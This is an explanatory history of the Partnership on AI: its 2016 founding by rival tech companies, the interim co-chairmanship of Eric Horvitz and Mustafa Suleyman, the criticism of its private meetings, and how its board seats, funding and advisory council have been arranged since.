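# Horvitz and Suleyman as founding co-chairs of the Partnership on AI

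## What was the Partnership on AI, and why did rival companies form it?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in which technology companies, universities, charities and campaign groups discuss the effects of artificial intelligence and write recommendations for the people who build and use it. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016 at the New York headquarters of Watson, IBM's AI division. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, took part under its own name, which is one reason counts of the founders vary between five and six. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, were PAI's first co-chairs.

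The founding companies were rivals. Parloff (2016) pointed out in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that they were increasingly using AI to compete with one another in consumer electronics and business software. Even before the launch, people disagreed about why these companies would set up a joint body on ethics. The companies spoke of common problems that research had neglected, while critics saw an industry writing its own rules in private. The founders answered the critics partly by promising company and non-company members equal numbers of board seats.

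### The launch announcement

The companies set out their plans in a joint press release, which IBM published and which survives as TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). Members would recommend best practices, conduct research and publish it under an open licence. The subjects included fairness, privacy, the reliability of AI systems and how people work alongside them. Each founding company would contribute money and research resources. The companies did not disclose how much money they would give; Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) reported only that they had pledged support for several years.

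A best practice here is a voluntary recommendation for how to do a job. Horvitz told Xconomy, as an example, that the Partnership on AI might study, or pay outside researchers to study, how companies across the industry should find and correct biases in their data. The Partnership's *About Us* page lists best practices as the first of four goals. The others are to improve public understanding of AI, to provide an open platform where researchers and the public can talk to each other, and to encourage socially useful projects that universities and company labs are not pursuing.

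The founders also published eight principles, listed in full on the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* page. Members promise to spread the benefits of AI to as many people as possible, listen to the public, keep research and dialogue open, and be accountable to a broad range of the people AI affects. They also promise to work to protect privacy, make systems robust, and oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. They want AI systems to be understandable and AI scientists and engineers to trust one another. Nearly all of these are promises to try, worded with verbs such as "seek", "strive" and "endeavor". The human rights clause comes closest to a prohibition, but the tenets include no penalty for ignoring it and no procedure for deciding whether a member has done so.

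Some of that softness may come from how the companies wrote the text. Horvitz told Xconomy that he had felt free to make decisions on Microsoft's behalf, but that during the drafting he sensed "some legal review going on" at other companies about what particular words would mean for business. He did not think anyone regarded the final wording as a compromise, but he had helped negotiate it, and no outsider could check his judgement.

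In the same press release the companies stated that PAI "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", though each founder already did plenty of lobbying separately. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) took the statement to hold "for the moment at least". Horvitz told Xconomy that PAI's research might still help regulators identify the specific contexts in which rules for AI would be appropriate. PAI has kept to roughly that position since. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), its first executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that PAI was not a lobbying organisation but did intend to be a resource for policymakers. By 2025, according to the ten-year timeline in the Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, it was contributing to the drafting of the code of practice for the European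 Union's AI Act. Informing lawmakers is hard to separate from persuading them here, since advice about where rules would be appropriate also implies where they would not be.

### Reasons for rivals to cooperate

Guruduth Banavar, an IBM vice president, told NPR that people at the companies had been discussing the idea informally for many years before the launch. The interview appears in WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). eWeek described a shorter timeline, reporting that research scientists at the five companies had held several conversations over the previous year or so and had begun informally discussing a joint nonprofit at some point in 2016.

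Horvitz told Xconomy that a company with a slightly better algorithm wins attention and customers, so competition had pushed the whole industry to work harder on algorithms while work on their social effects fell behind. He pointed to developers who trained systems on data with hidden biases, often without knowing it until someone else noticed a bad decision. He also gave the example of a doctor who might learn from a program that a patient was at high risk of returning to hospital but have no way to find out why. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, told NPR that companies had sometimes had to make up their own best practices. NPR's reporter also cited recent failures, including a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that quickly became offensive through its conversations with users, and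 a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

The partnership also had a commercial side, which the founders did not hide. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, said in a launch statement that it would "improve customer trust and benefit society". Companies in the industry largely share that trust, because a scandal over one company's system can make customers wary of everyone's. Parloff thought PAI aimed at least partly to calm public fears about AI. Horvitz had studied those fears with Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford. They analysed thirty years of New York Times articles about AI and found that coverage had grown sharply since 2009 and was more often optimistic than pessimistic, but that worries about ethics, jobs and loss of control had grown in recent years.

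On 1 September 2016, four weeks before the launch, John Markoff reported in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, in The New York Times, that researchers from the five companies had been meeting to discuss the effects of AI on jobs, transport and warfare. Four people involved in the effort described its basic intention to Markoff, but none had permission to speak publicly. The group did not yet have a name, though a memorandum circulating among the companies included a tentative plan to announce it in mid-September. The companies had not settled whether DeepMind could take part separately from its parent. Another unnamed source said the organisers had modelled the group on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work together on privacy and freedom of expression.

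Markoff wrote that one main concern in the industry was that regulators would make rules for its AI work, and that the companies were therefore trying to design a "self-policing organization". This is usually called self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules, in place of government rules or before any exist. A current example is the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers and investment firms and can fine those that break its rules.

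Markoff wrote that fear of regulation lay behind PAI, but he did not attribute the claim to any of his sources, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* treated it as his inference. The people who spoke to him on the record were milder. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, accepted that government had a role but complained that policies often lag behind technologies. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that there was "a right way and a wrong way" to regulate. Stone was speaking for a Stanford University study of AI, whose panel had just concluded that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much between fields. He did not represent the companies, although Horvitz had funded the Stanford project.

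It is plausible that the companies formed PAI partly to keep regulators away, and Kenny's remark fits that motive, but no founder is on record as stating it. The founding of PAI does not settle the question, because a company that sincerely wanted better practices would also have had reason to join. It is clearer that PAI at its launch was, at most, a weak form of self-regulation. Banavar conceded on WRVO that it could not stop rogue uses of AI and that its purpose was in effect advisory. It could recommend standards but had no way to enforce them.

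### Private meetings and public promises

Within days of Markoff's article, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil responded angrily on her blog in *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*. She focused on the sentence in which the four unnamed people said the aim was to ensure that AI research benefited people and did not hurt them. She objected that the public had no way of knowing how these insiders understood benefit and harm, whom they expected AI to harm, or how they would measure it. "That's not good enough," she wrote. "This should be an open, public discussion."

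O'Neil's complaint would hold even if everyone in those meetings had good intentions. Saying that a technology benefits people means deciding which people count and what they may have to give up. She objected that employees of five very powerful companies were making those decisions where nobody else could hear their reasoning.

At the launch, the founders promised almost exactly what she had asked for. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote that the new organisation would be a forum for open discussion and called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". eWeek reported that PAI would publicly share all its work and details of its discussions and meetings. The companies also gave up their anonymity. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, named Francesca Rossi of IBM, Herbrich of Amazon, Greg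 Corrado of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook as the people in charge alongside the two co-chairs.

That met part of the objection, but the promise covered only future meetings, and the companies had already agreed on the tenets in private. The first tenet commits members to benefiting "as many people as possible" but leaves open what counts as a benefit, the question O'Neil wanted to hear argued in public.

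The founders said that they would share control with outsiders as well as work openly. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board of directors has the last word. The directors are legally responsible for keeping the organisation solvent and true to its purpose, they approve its strategy and budget, and they normally appoint the executive who runs it from day to day. In a multistakeholder organisation, companies, civil society groups, academics and others all take part in the work or in the governance. Taking part in the work doesn't guarantee a role in governance, because an organisation can invite charities to its meetings and still leave control of the board to the companies that fund it.

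### Apple, and who counts as a founder

Apple was missing from the launch release, although NPR reported the same day that it was in talks to join. It became a member on 27 January 2017, with a seat on the board, as AFP reported in *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017). PAI still admitted it as a founding member. Apple's spokeswoman, Jenny Murphy, said in TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* that Tom Gruber and others at Apple had been working with the group behind the scenes since before the launch, and that Apple had given input on the memorandum of understanding and the tenets. She said Apple had not been able to complete its membership by September. Charles King, an analyst whom TechNewsWorld consulted, suspected that Apple had also wanted to see how serious the others were.

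If Murphy's account is right, the title is fair. It would also mean that a sixth company helped shape the founding principles and that readers of the launch release could not have known this. O'Neil's complaint would then have some merit, even after the promises of openness.

PAI's own pages differ on whether Apple was a founding company. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Apple as one of six large companies whose researchers led the organisation when it was established in late 2016, and *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* includes it among the "founding for-profit Partners". The ten-year timeline from 2026 lists five founding companies, without Apple. Both versions are defensible, depending on whether founders are identified by their involvement in the work or by the formal paperwork.

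Accounts differ on whether civil society organisations helped found the Partnership on AI (PAI). Its *Transparency and Governance* page says it was "originally established by a coalition" of technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions. The September 2016 release names only companies as founders and describes PAI as still "in discussions" with two outside bodies, AAAI and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research group. Endorsements on PAI's older website also suggest that companies founded it. Kambhampati, for AAAI, welcomed its formation "by the industry leaders", and Oren Etzioni, the Allen Institute's chief executive, looked forward to joining it.

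Lyons chose her words more carefully in 2018, when she told Congress that PAI "was designed as a multistakeholder entity" from the outset. This is consistent with the launch release, in which the companies said they would invite academics, nonprofits and specialists in ethics onto the board. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, Horvitz later recalled wanting a balance between civil society, industry, academia and philanthropy. But according to the older FAQ, this plan was not fulfilled until 2017, when six nonprofit directors joined the board. By then the companies had already chosen the organisation's purposes and published its tenets, which, as far as the public record shows, only companies had written.

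## What did the interim co-chairs do, and when did the arrangement end?

Horvitz and Suleyman were to co-chair PAI "in the interim", according to MediaPost's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft Announce AI Partnership*, because the founders had not yet filled the board. In practice, their job was to turn an agreement among five companies into an organisation with outsiders on its board. Reporters recorded their public statements fairly well, but much less is known about who picked them, how they divided the work, and what day each stopped being co-chair.

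### The co-chairs and their colleagues

Horvitz was well connected among academic computer scientists. Besides running Microsoft's Redmond lab, he had been president of AAAI, a scientific society already in talks with PAI about taking part. As AAAI president around 2009, he organised a study in which AI researchers assessed the likelihood of artificial "super-intelligence". Xconomy recalled that the results made the front page of The New York Times. He had thus brought scientists together once before to discuss public fears about AI, though for a scientific society rather than a group of companies.

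He also had ties to the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computer science researchers in universities and industry. Hager, in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, described him as a former member of its council and co-chair of its AI task force. The consortium and AAAI both endorsed PAI on its website. Horvitz's standing probably helped win them over, but some of PAI's first endorsements therefore came from bodies he had helped to run.

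Suleyman had founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He was its chief product officer and then, after Google bought the company, its head of applied AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to join its AI team* (2019). He was not a research scientist, but before DeepMind he had worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London and as a negotiator for clients including the United Nations, which was perhaps better preparation for building a coalition of rivals.

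The other company representatives were mostly senior researchers. Yann LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, Francesca Rossi was a research scientist at IBM, and Ralf Herbrich was Amazon's director of machine learning. Greg Corrado, a senior scientist at Google, had co-founded its Google Brain team.

Reports at the launch differed on what these people would do. MediaPost described Herbrich and Corrado as executive staff. Parloff wrote that Herbrich and LeCun would represent their companies on the board, which is more likely to be right, since both were directors by January. He also wrote that Google's representative would come from DeepMind, which suggested Suleyman. The caption to the launch photograph in Suleyman's blog post is consistent with this. It lists him as the founding member for "Google/DeepMind" and leaves out Corrado, although Corrado held Google's board seat four months later.

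### What the launch settled and what it left open

The nonprofit did not yet exist when the companies announced in September 2016 that they "will create" it. The Partnership on AI listed 2017 as its year of formation in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), but its FAQ gives late 2016 as the date of its formal establishment. The earlier date probably refers to the public launch and the later one to legal registration. If so, Horvitz and Suleyman led an agreement among companies in the autumn of 2016, before there was a legal entity whose directors could be held to account.

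Under the plan on the launch website, which MediaPost quoted, the board would commission conferences, projects and working groups, and executive staff would carry them out. An executive director would manage daily operations. The founders had nobody for that post, and the Partnership on AI (PAI) was still looking in May 2017. It announced the appointment of Terah Lyons that October, more than a year after the launch. A few days after the launch, McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) noted that the website had few specifics about how PAI would proceed and that its events page was blank.

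The companies had not disclosed the size of their pledges, but tax data on ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that PAI took in about $7.5 million in contributions in 2017 and spent about $0.8 million. The data do not separate company money from foundation grants, so they do not show how much each founding company paid.

The balance of the board was one of the few things the founders had settled. In the launch release, which TelecomTV carried, they promised "equal representation of corporate and non-corporate members". Parloff reported that the board would have ten members, one from each of the five companies and five from universities and nonprofits. When Apple joined in January 2017, the companies had six seats, and six nonprofit directors joined to match them.

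The founders had published the plan for the 2017 board on the first day, so it was not a concession to people who complained about industry control after the launch. Earlier critics could have influenced it. Cathy O'Neil had attacked the companies' private meetings in early September, weeks before the launch. But the idea of working with outsiders seems to be older than her complaint, since one of John Markoff's sources had already named the Global Network Initiative as the group's model. No founder has explained on the record when or why the companies settled on equal numbers.

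The promise was also vague. "Non-corporate" could describe both a computer scientist who was friendly with the companies and a civil rights lawyer who distrusted them. The founders did not specify how many seats each kind of outsider would get or who would make the appointments.

### Invitations and the talks with Apple

Horvitz did much of the talking at the launch. He told Xconomy that the founders were designing PAI to be "fiercely independent", with company directors balanced by people from policy, law, science and society. This was still only an aim, because company employees filled all the leading roles the founders had announced, and the founding companies had promised the money. In a statement on PAI's website, Horvitz wrote that he was thrilled to have "other stakeholders at the table", including people from ethics, law and the general public. Hager quoted part of it in his post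 about the launch, so Horvitz probably wrote it before any outsider had joined the board.

The invitation to outsiders was nonetheless broad, and the companies expected to announce more participants soon. Suleyman told reporters that AI's success depended on public involvement as well as good algorithms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016). In his blog post, he wrote that he wanted to make it easier for people in other fields to "understand, assess and engage with" the companies' scientific breakthroughs. Letting outsiders assess the work goes further than asking for their opinions, but he did not explain what access to the companies' systems or data they would need, or whether they would get it.

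Reporters also asked about Apple, the most obvious absentee. Horvitz replied that the founders had been in discussions with the company, that it was enthusiastic, and that he would "personally hope to see them join". When Apple joined in January, he said it had been working with PAI from the beginning. The two statements are compatible, but he had not mentioned that work in his earlier reply.

### Choosing the independent directors

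The choice of the six nonprofit directors, whom PAI called independent members, probably mattered more than anything else in the interim period. The only known account of it is from Horvitz, in a report by the news site Quartz that survives as Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017). He said PAI's board had selected the directors for their expertise in civil rights, economics and open research.

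Three of the six closely match those fields. Carol Rose ran the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Jason Furman had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that promised open access to its research. The others were Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, and Subbarao Kambhampati of AAAI. They first joined as individuals because PAI had not yet finished admitting their organisations.

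Horvitz did not say who was on the board that selected the outside directors. No outsider had joined it by then, so it must have consisted of the company representatives, which means the companies chose the people who were supposed to balance them. Any new organisation has this difficulty, since somebody has to pick the first outsiders. The founders could have reduced it by asking civil society groups to nominate their own directors, but Horvitz did not mention any such step. He later told the MacArthur Foundation that the founders had wanted "a deep sense of a democratic process" in their conversations. They may well have achieved that, but they did not fill the first board democratically.

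The companies chose people with different views of the industry. Rose told Quartz that she would back out if PAI turned out to be toothless, and she called the work of AI developers "deeply political". She wanted to know whether AI would serve the richest one per cent or everybody else. Furman was more sympathetic to the industry. He thought the economy needed more AI, but that people would accept it only if they got the benefits without the harms. He thought this would take some public policy as well as best practices. Kambhampati had welcomed PAI warmly at its launch. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, like AAAI, had been in talks with the companies in September, but it got no board seat and joined as an ordinary partner in May 2017.

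### The letter to prospective partners

Horvitz and Suleyman also wrote a letter to organisations considering joining, which they signed as "Founding Co-Chairs". They began with the promise of recent advances and then listed their worries, including safety, fairness, and the possibility that AI might influence people in ways no one intended. They expected AI to create great wealth but were unsure how widely it would be shared. They added that they had designed PAI partly to direct more effort towards problems in health, transport, education and science.

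They told prospective partners that PAI would be a place for "open critique and reflection", with a structure that ensured "balanced governance by diverse stakeholders". They also wrote that the partners would determine its activities, which overstated the partners' control. Under the plan that PAI published in January 2017, the board set the direction and a steering committee commissioned and evaluated the work. An organisation without a board seat could take part in projects and argue for new ones, but it had no vote on the board's decisions.

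The letter to prospective partners is undated, but it probably came later in 2017, since PAI promised that January to explain after its first board meeting how other organisations could join. The word "founding" also suggests that the two men's role as co-chairs had ended by then. PAI kept the title, and its FAQ still directed readers to the letter in 2021.

### The end of the interim period

Quartz was still calling Horvitz interim co-chair in late January 2017. On 27 January, PAI announced its full board of twelve in a statement preserved in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). The statement lists Horvitz only as the director from Microsoft, names no chair, and does not mention Suleyman. Corrado took the seat for Google and DeepMind.

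The board met for the first time on 3 February in San Francisco, according to The Sociable's *Partnership on AI holds 1st board meeting, research activities to be announced* (2017). This is the most sensible end date for the interim arrangement, because the co-chairs had been standing in for a full board and PAI now had one. The date is still an inference, as no available source records an election of a chair at that meeting or a decision to end the co-chairmanship. Suleyman had probably given up the role by then, since he was not among the directors.

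It is also unclear when Horvitz became sole chair. PAI's tax return for 2017, reproduced by ProPublica, lists him as chair and nobody as co-chair. The Partnership on AI (2023) later called him its "Founding Board Chair" and Sears its "Founding Vice Chair", which suggests that both had held those posts since the full board started work. If so, a chair from a company and a vice chair from a foundation replaced two co-chairs from companies.

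Suleyman did rejoin the board. The tax return for 2017 lists him as a director and omits Corrado, but it doesn't reliably show who was serving in a given month. It includes Jerremy Holland of Apple, who has said that he joined in 2018, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of Facebook. It omits Tom Gruber and LeCun, whom the Partnership on AI (PAI) says those two men replaced. PAI apparently took at least some of the names from the board at the time staff prepared the return, which nonprofits normally do the following year. No source gives the date Suleyman took the seat, but it was after the January 2017 announcement and most likely before the end of 2018.

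Google and DeepMind share one board seat, which "rotates year over year", according to the Partnership on AI's governance page. That would explain the change, since Corrado would have taken the first turn for Google and Suleyman a later one for DeepMind. The rotation can't have been strictly annual, because Suleyman is on the returns for both 2017 and 2018, and a roster from 2021 includes Corrado alongside a director from DeepMind.

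Suleyman announced in December 2019 that he was moving to Google to work on AI policy. On 26 February 2020 the Partnership on AI (PAI) named Thore Graepel, who led a research group at DeepMind, to take over his "DeepMind seat" (*Welcoming New PAI Board Members*, 2020). PAI gave no reason for the change, but it was probably Suleyman's move to Google.

Horvitz chaired the board until October 2023, when Holland succeeded him. Both former co-chairs now work at Microsoft, where Horvitz is chief scientific officer and Suleyman runs the Microsoft AI division.

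## How did nonprofits get half the board seats, and what do those seats control?

The founding companies promised outsiders half the board in 2016 and chose the six outside directors themselves in January 2017. PAI announced the full board of twelve on 27 January. The company directors were Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Francesca Rossi (IBM), Yann LeCun (Facebook), Ralf Herbrich (Amazon), Tom Gruber (Apple) and Greg Corrado (Google and DeepMind). The independent directors were Dario Amodei (OpenAI), Jason Furman (Peterson Institute for International Economics), Subbarao Kambhampati (AAAI and Arizona State University), Deirdre Mulligan (University of California, Berkeley), Carol Rose (ACLU) and Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation).

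PAI gave all twelve directors equal votes, according to its announcement, which MacDailyNews reposted. Assuming the board decides by simple majority, the six nonprofit directors could block any proposal by voting together, but they needed at least one company director's vote to pass one. The same was true in reverse for the company directors.

The board was to appoint the executive director and set the limits of an executive steering committee's work. PAI also promised balanced representation among its executives and in its operations, but it gave numbers only for the board.

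### Company seats and nonprofit seats

The Partnership on AI's bylaws now require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, according to its governance page. Google and DeepMind share one seat.

The founding companies' board seats belong to the companies rather than to individual directors. When Jerremy Holland and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela joined the board, the Partnership on AI explained that each founding company's director serves a limited term on the company's behalf. In 2020 Prem Natarajan took what the Partnership on AI called Herbrich's "previous Amazon seat".

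PAI appointed the independent directors as individuals, unlike those from the founding companies. Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, nevertheless described them as representatives of their organisations. When they left, PAI mostly chose new directors from other organisations. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page, whose roster dates from before August 2025, still lists a director from each of the six founding companies. Of the seven organisations named beside the independent directors in January 2017, only the ACLU and OpenAI still have a director listed, and by the time of the roster OpenAI was hard to call a nonprofit.

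This turnover let more nonprofits take part, but most of them, unlike the companies, could not plan on staying on the board for years.

### What the board decides

The board approves PAI's strategy and the overall framework for its research, and no organisation can become a Partner without its approval. At a two-day retreat in Chicago in 2017, which the Partnership on AI described that May, the directors decided to set up working groups on best practices, a fellowship for people at civil society organisations, a prize for research papers and a series of "grand challenges" on social problems. PAI admitted twenty-two new Partners at about the same time, eight of them for-profit and fourteen nonprofit.

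Directors do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. The Partnership on AI says this stops them from dictating findings or recommendations, even when those conflict with the founding companies' commercial interests. This is a sensible protection, because without it a director from a company that sells face recognition software could try to weaken a recommendation about face recognition.

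But the rule restricts nonprofit directors just as much. A civil liberties lawyer on the board could argue that PAI should study face recognition, and vote for a strategy that included it, but could not insist that the resulting report make a strong recommendation. Nonprofit directors therefore have half the say over PAI's agenda and membership, but no formal say over a particular report's conclusions, which staff and Partners work out together.

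The governance page does not mention the executive steering committee planned in 2017. PAI now uses the term "steering committee" for groups that work on a single subject. PAI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the members of one such committee, on AI and philanthropy. They included staff from Amazon Web Services, Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm), foundations, and the AI Now Institute, a research group. As PAI describes it, the bylaw on equal numbers covers only the board.

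### Who pays

PAI started with multi-year grants from the six founding companies. Every for-profit Partner now makes an annual charitable contribution. Under PAI's rules, its main corporate funding goes towards general running costs, and companies cannot earmark it for a particular project. This makes it harder for a company to buy a favourable study, but a company that disliked PAI's direction could still stop giving.

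The risk is greater for an organisation that spends more than it takes in. PAI ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, according to its tax returns on ProPublica. Its revenue had reached $10.2 million in 2018 but was between about $6.0 million and $7.7 million in each of those five years. Its net assets fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023, so it was covering part of its spending with money from its first two years. Revenue recovered to $9.0 million in 2024, and PAI had a surplus again.

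The returns do not give the corporate share of this money. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), the return for 2024, does indicate how far PAI relies on large donors, because a US public charity has to show that its support is reasonably broad. PAI received $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024. The threshold for each donor in this test is 2% of total support, or about $700,000 over the five years. Gifts above that threshold came to $15.0 million, so large donors provided at least 45% of the contributions. They could have been companies, foundations or both.

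In its review of 2025, the Partnership on AI (PAI) reported that 53% of its revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. Companies thus supplied slightly more than half the money, and the rules give them half the board seats. The corporate share was probably higher at the start, when the founders' grants supported PAI.

Foundations can also both fund the Partnership on AI (PAI) and hold a board seat. An older version of the governance page, on PAI's archived website, lists MacArthur and Ford among its funders. Sears of MacArthur was the board's first vice-chair, and Lori McGlinchey of Ford joined the board in 2024. Ford is also a founding partner of Humanity AI, a $500 million philanthropic programme, according to PAI. In May 2026 PAI announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, and its *Latest Posts* page describes the grant as being for AI transparency and accountability. Unlike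 companies, foundations can evidently give PAI money for a stated purpose routinely.

### Counting the seats

Readers can check the bylaw against the lists of directors that PAI has published or filed. An archived page for 2021, Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, lists thirteen board members. Seven worked for companies: Candela, Corrado, Holland, Horvitz, Natarajan, Rossi and Thore Graepel of DeepMind. The other six were Furman, Rose, Sears, Angela Glover Blackwell of the campaign group PolicyLink, Ayanna Howard of Ohio State University, and Rebecca Finlay.

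That makes six seats each only if Google and DeepMind count as one, which they probably should. The tax return for 2020 lists Graepel without Corrado and the return for 2021 lists Corrado without Graepel, so the web page may have listed both men during a handover. It is less clear whether Finlay should count as a nonprofit director. She joined the board in 2020 from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, but by the time of the 2021 page she was PAI's acting executive director. Without her, the nonprofit side had five directors from outside PAI.

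The table compares five lists. It counts OpenAI as a company and the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, as a not-for-profit. It leaves out PAI's chief executive except in 2021, when PAI listed Finlay with the board.

| List of directors | From companies | Others |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 announcement (MacDailyNews) | 6 | 6 |
| Tax return for 2018 (ProPublica) | 6 | 3 |
| Team page from 2021 (Partnership on AI) | 7 | 6 |
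| Tax return for 2022 (ProPublica) | 5 | 6 |
| Team page from before August 2025 (Partnership on AI) | 9 | 9 |

The most striking gap is in the 2018 return, which lists a director from every founding company but omits Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan. Blackwell and Howard first appear on the 2019 return. If these lists are right, company directors outnumbered the others by two to one for at least part of that time, and the nonprofit directors had lost their veto. However, PAI's early returns do not reliably show who was serving in a given month, and no other source confirms the gap. The 2022 list has the opposite imbalance because it includes no director from Amazon.

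Nonprofits hold nine of the 18 seats on the most recent full roster. PAI had enlarged the board in 2024, when it appointed six directors and Horvitz and Sears left, in what it described as a planned expansion. Three of the new directors came from universities or the Ford Foundation, one from the ACLU, one from Microsoft, and one from Capital One, an American bank.

PAI's return for 2024 reports nineteen voting members at the end of the year but names only eighteen directors besides Finlay, who was by then chief executive. She is the most likely nineteenth member. If she does have a vote, a nonprofit employee appointed by the board could break a tie between its two halves.

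The same return classes seventeen of the nineteen as "independent". For tax purposes, this means that the organisation does not employ them and has no significant financial dealings with them or their families. PAI's January 2017 announcement used the word differently. Under the tax definition, a director can work for a company that donates to PAI and still be independent. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2023), which covers 2020, lists all ten voting members as independent, including those from Microsoft and Apple.

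### Is OpenAI a company or a nonprofit?

OpenAI was on the nonprofit side in 2017. Amodei was one of the six independent directors, and in May the Partnership on AI (PAI) named OpenAI among its existing nonprofit Partners, along with AAAI and the ACLU. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. Brittany Smith, OpenAI's head of UK policy and partnerships, joined PAI's board in October 2023, but PAI did not specify in its announcement which kind of seat she took.

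Eight of the eighteen directors on the latest roster clearly work for companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Another eight come from universities, foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits. The remaining two are Smith, of OpenAI, and Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC. The two sides are equal only if PAI counts one of them as a company director and the other as a not-for-profit director. Because the BBC has no shareholders, PAI almost certainly counts Smith as the company director.

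This is inferred from arithmetic and assumes that PAI followed its own bylaw that year. It also doesn't entirely fit the headline of a 2026 PAI announcement, which listed new board leaders from the BBC, Capital One "and the Nonprofit Sector", as though the BBC were outside that sector. The classification also affects money, because for-profit Partners must make an annual contribution.

OpenAI's move shows a weakness in the rule. A director's side depends on their employer, which may itself change sides, and directors also change jobs. Natarajan left the board as Amazon's director and came back in 2024 from Capital One. Graepel had a part-time chair at University College London while he held DeepMind's seat. The not-for-profit side is also so broad that PAI could satisfy the bylaw without appointing any campaigners. On the latest roster it includes a foundation, a disarmament centre, three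 universities and a broadcaster, and the ACLU is the only well-known campaigning organisation.

### The chairs

Employees of founding companies chaired the board for about its first nine years. When Holland succeeded Horvitz in October 2023, two vice-chairs, Aythora and Joelle Pineau of Meta, replaced Sears. Aythora had joined the board only in October 2022, according to Partnership on AI's *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity*.

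Aythora succeeded Holland in March 2026 and became the first chair from outside the founding companies. His vice-chairs are Natarajan and Nicol Turner Lee, a technology policy researcher who founded the AI Equity Lab. For the first time, none of the three works for a founding company. Under the 2017 rules, the chair has one vote, like every other board member. The governance page lists no further powers, although nonprofit chairs normally run meetings and help set the agenda.

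In August 2025, the Partnership on AI announced that Helen King of Google DeepMind and Roslyn Docktor of IBM were joining the board as Ben Coppin and Rossi, from the same companies, left. Rossi was the last of the twelve directors from January 2017 still on the board. Christina Colclough, who campaigns for workers' rights and founded The Why Not Lab, joined as William Covington of the University of Washington's law school left. Nonprofits would still have held half the seats after these changes if The Why Not Lab counts as a nonprofit, which PAI did not specify.

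King is in charge of DeepMind's responsible AI strategy, and Docktor runs IBM's technology policy. Microsoft's director, Natasha Crampton, is its chief responsible AI officer. In 2017 the companies mostly sent senior researchers. People who work on policy may be better able to get a company to adopt a recommendation, but they may also be more practised at defending the company's position.

It is unclear whether the numbers were still equal after March 2026. Holland's term had ended and he had become chair emeritus, but the Partnership on AI did not name another director from Apple. Horvitz had stayed on the board for a while with the same title, so Holland may have too.

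### The SAIGE Council

PAI has also added an advisory body that the bylaw does not cover, the SAIGE Council. It launched on 29 October 2025, according to the list of announcements on PAI's *Workstream* page. The Council began with thirteen experts from fields including computer science, economics and philosophy. Seven worked at universities, and three worked for OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In PAI's launch announcement, Finlay presented the Council as a way to ensure the quality and independence of PAI's guidance.

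The SAIGE Council's powers are only advisory. According to Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* page, members advise on PAI's new strategic plan, identify questions that need research and recommend actions. They have no votes on the board, which still has to approve the strategy, and Finlay chairs their meetings. The Council can give the board better outside advice, but PAI has described no way for it to overrule the board or publish against the chief executive's wishes.

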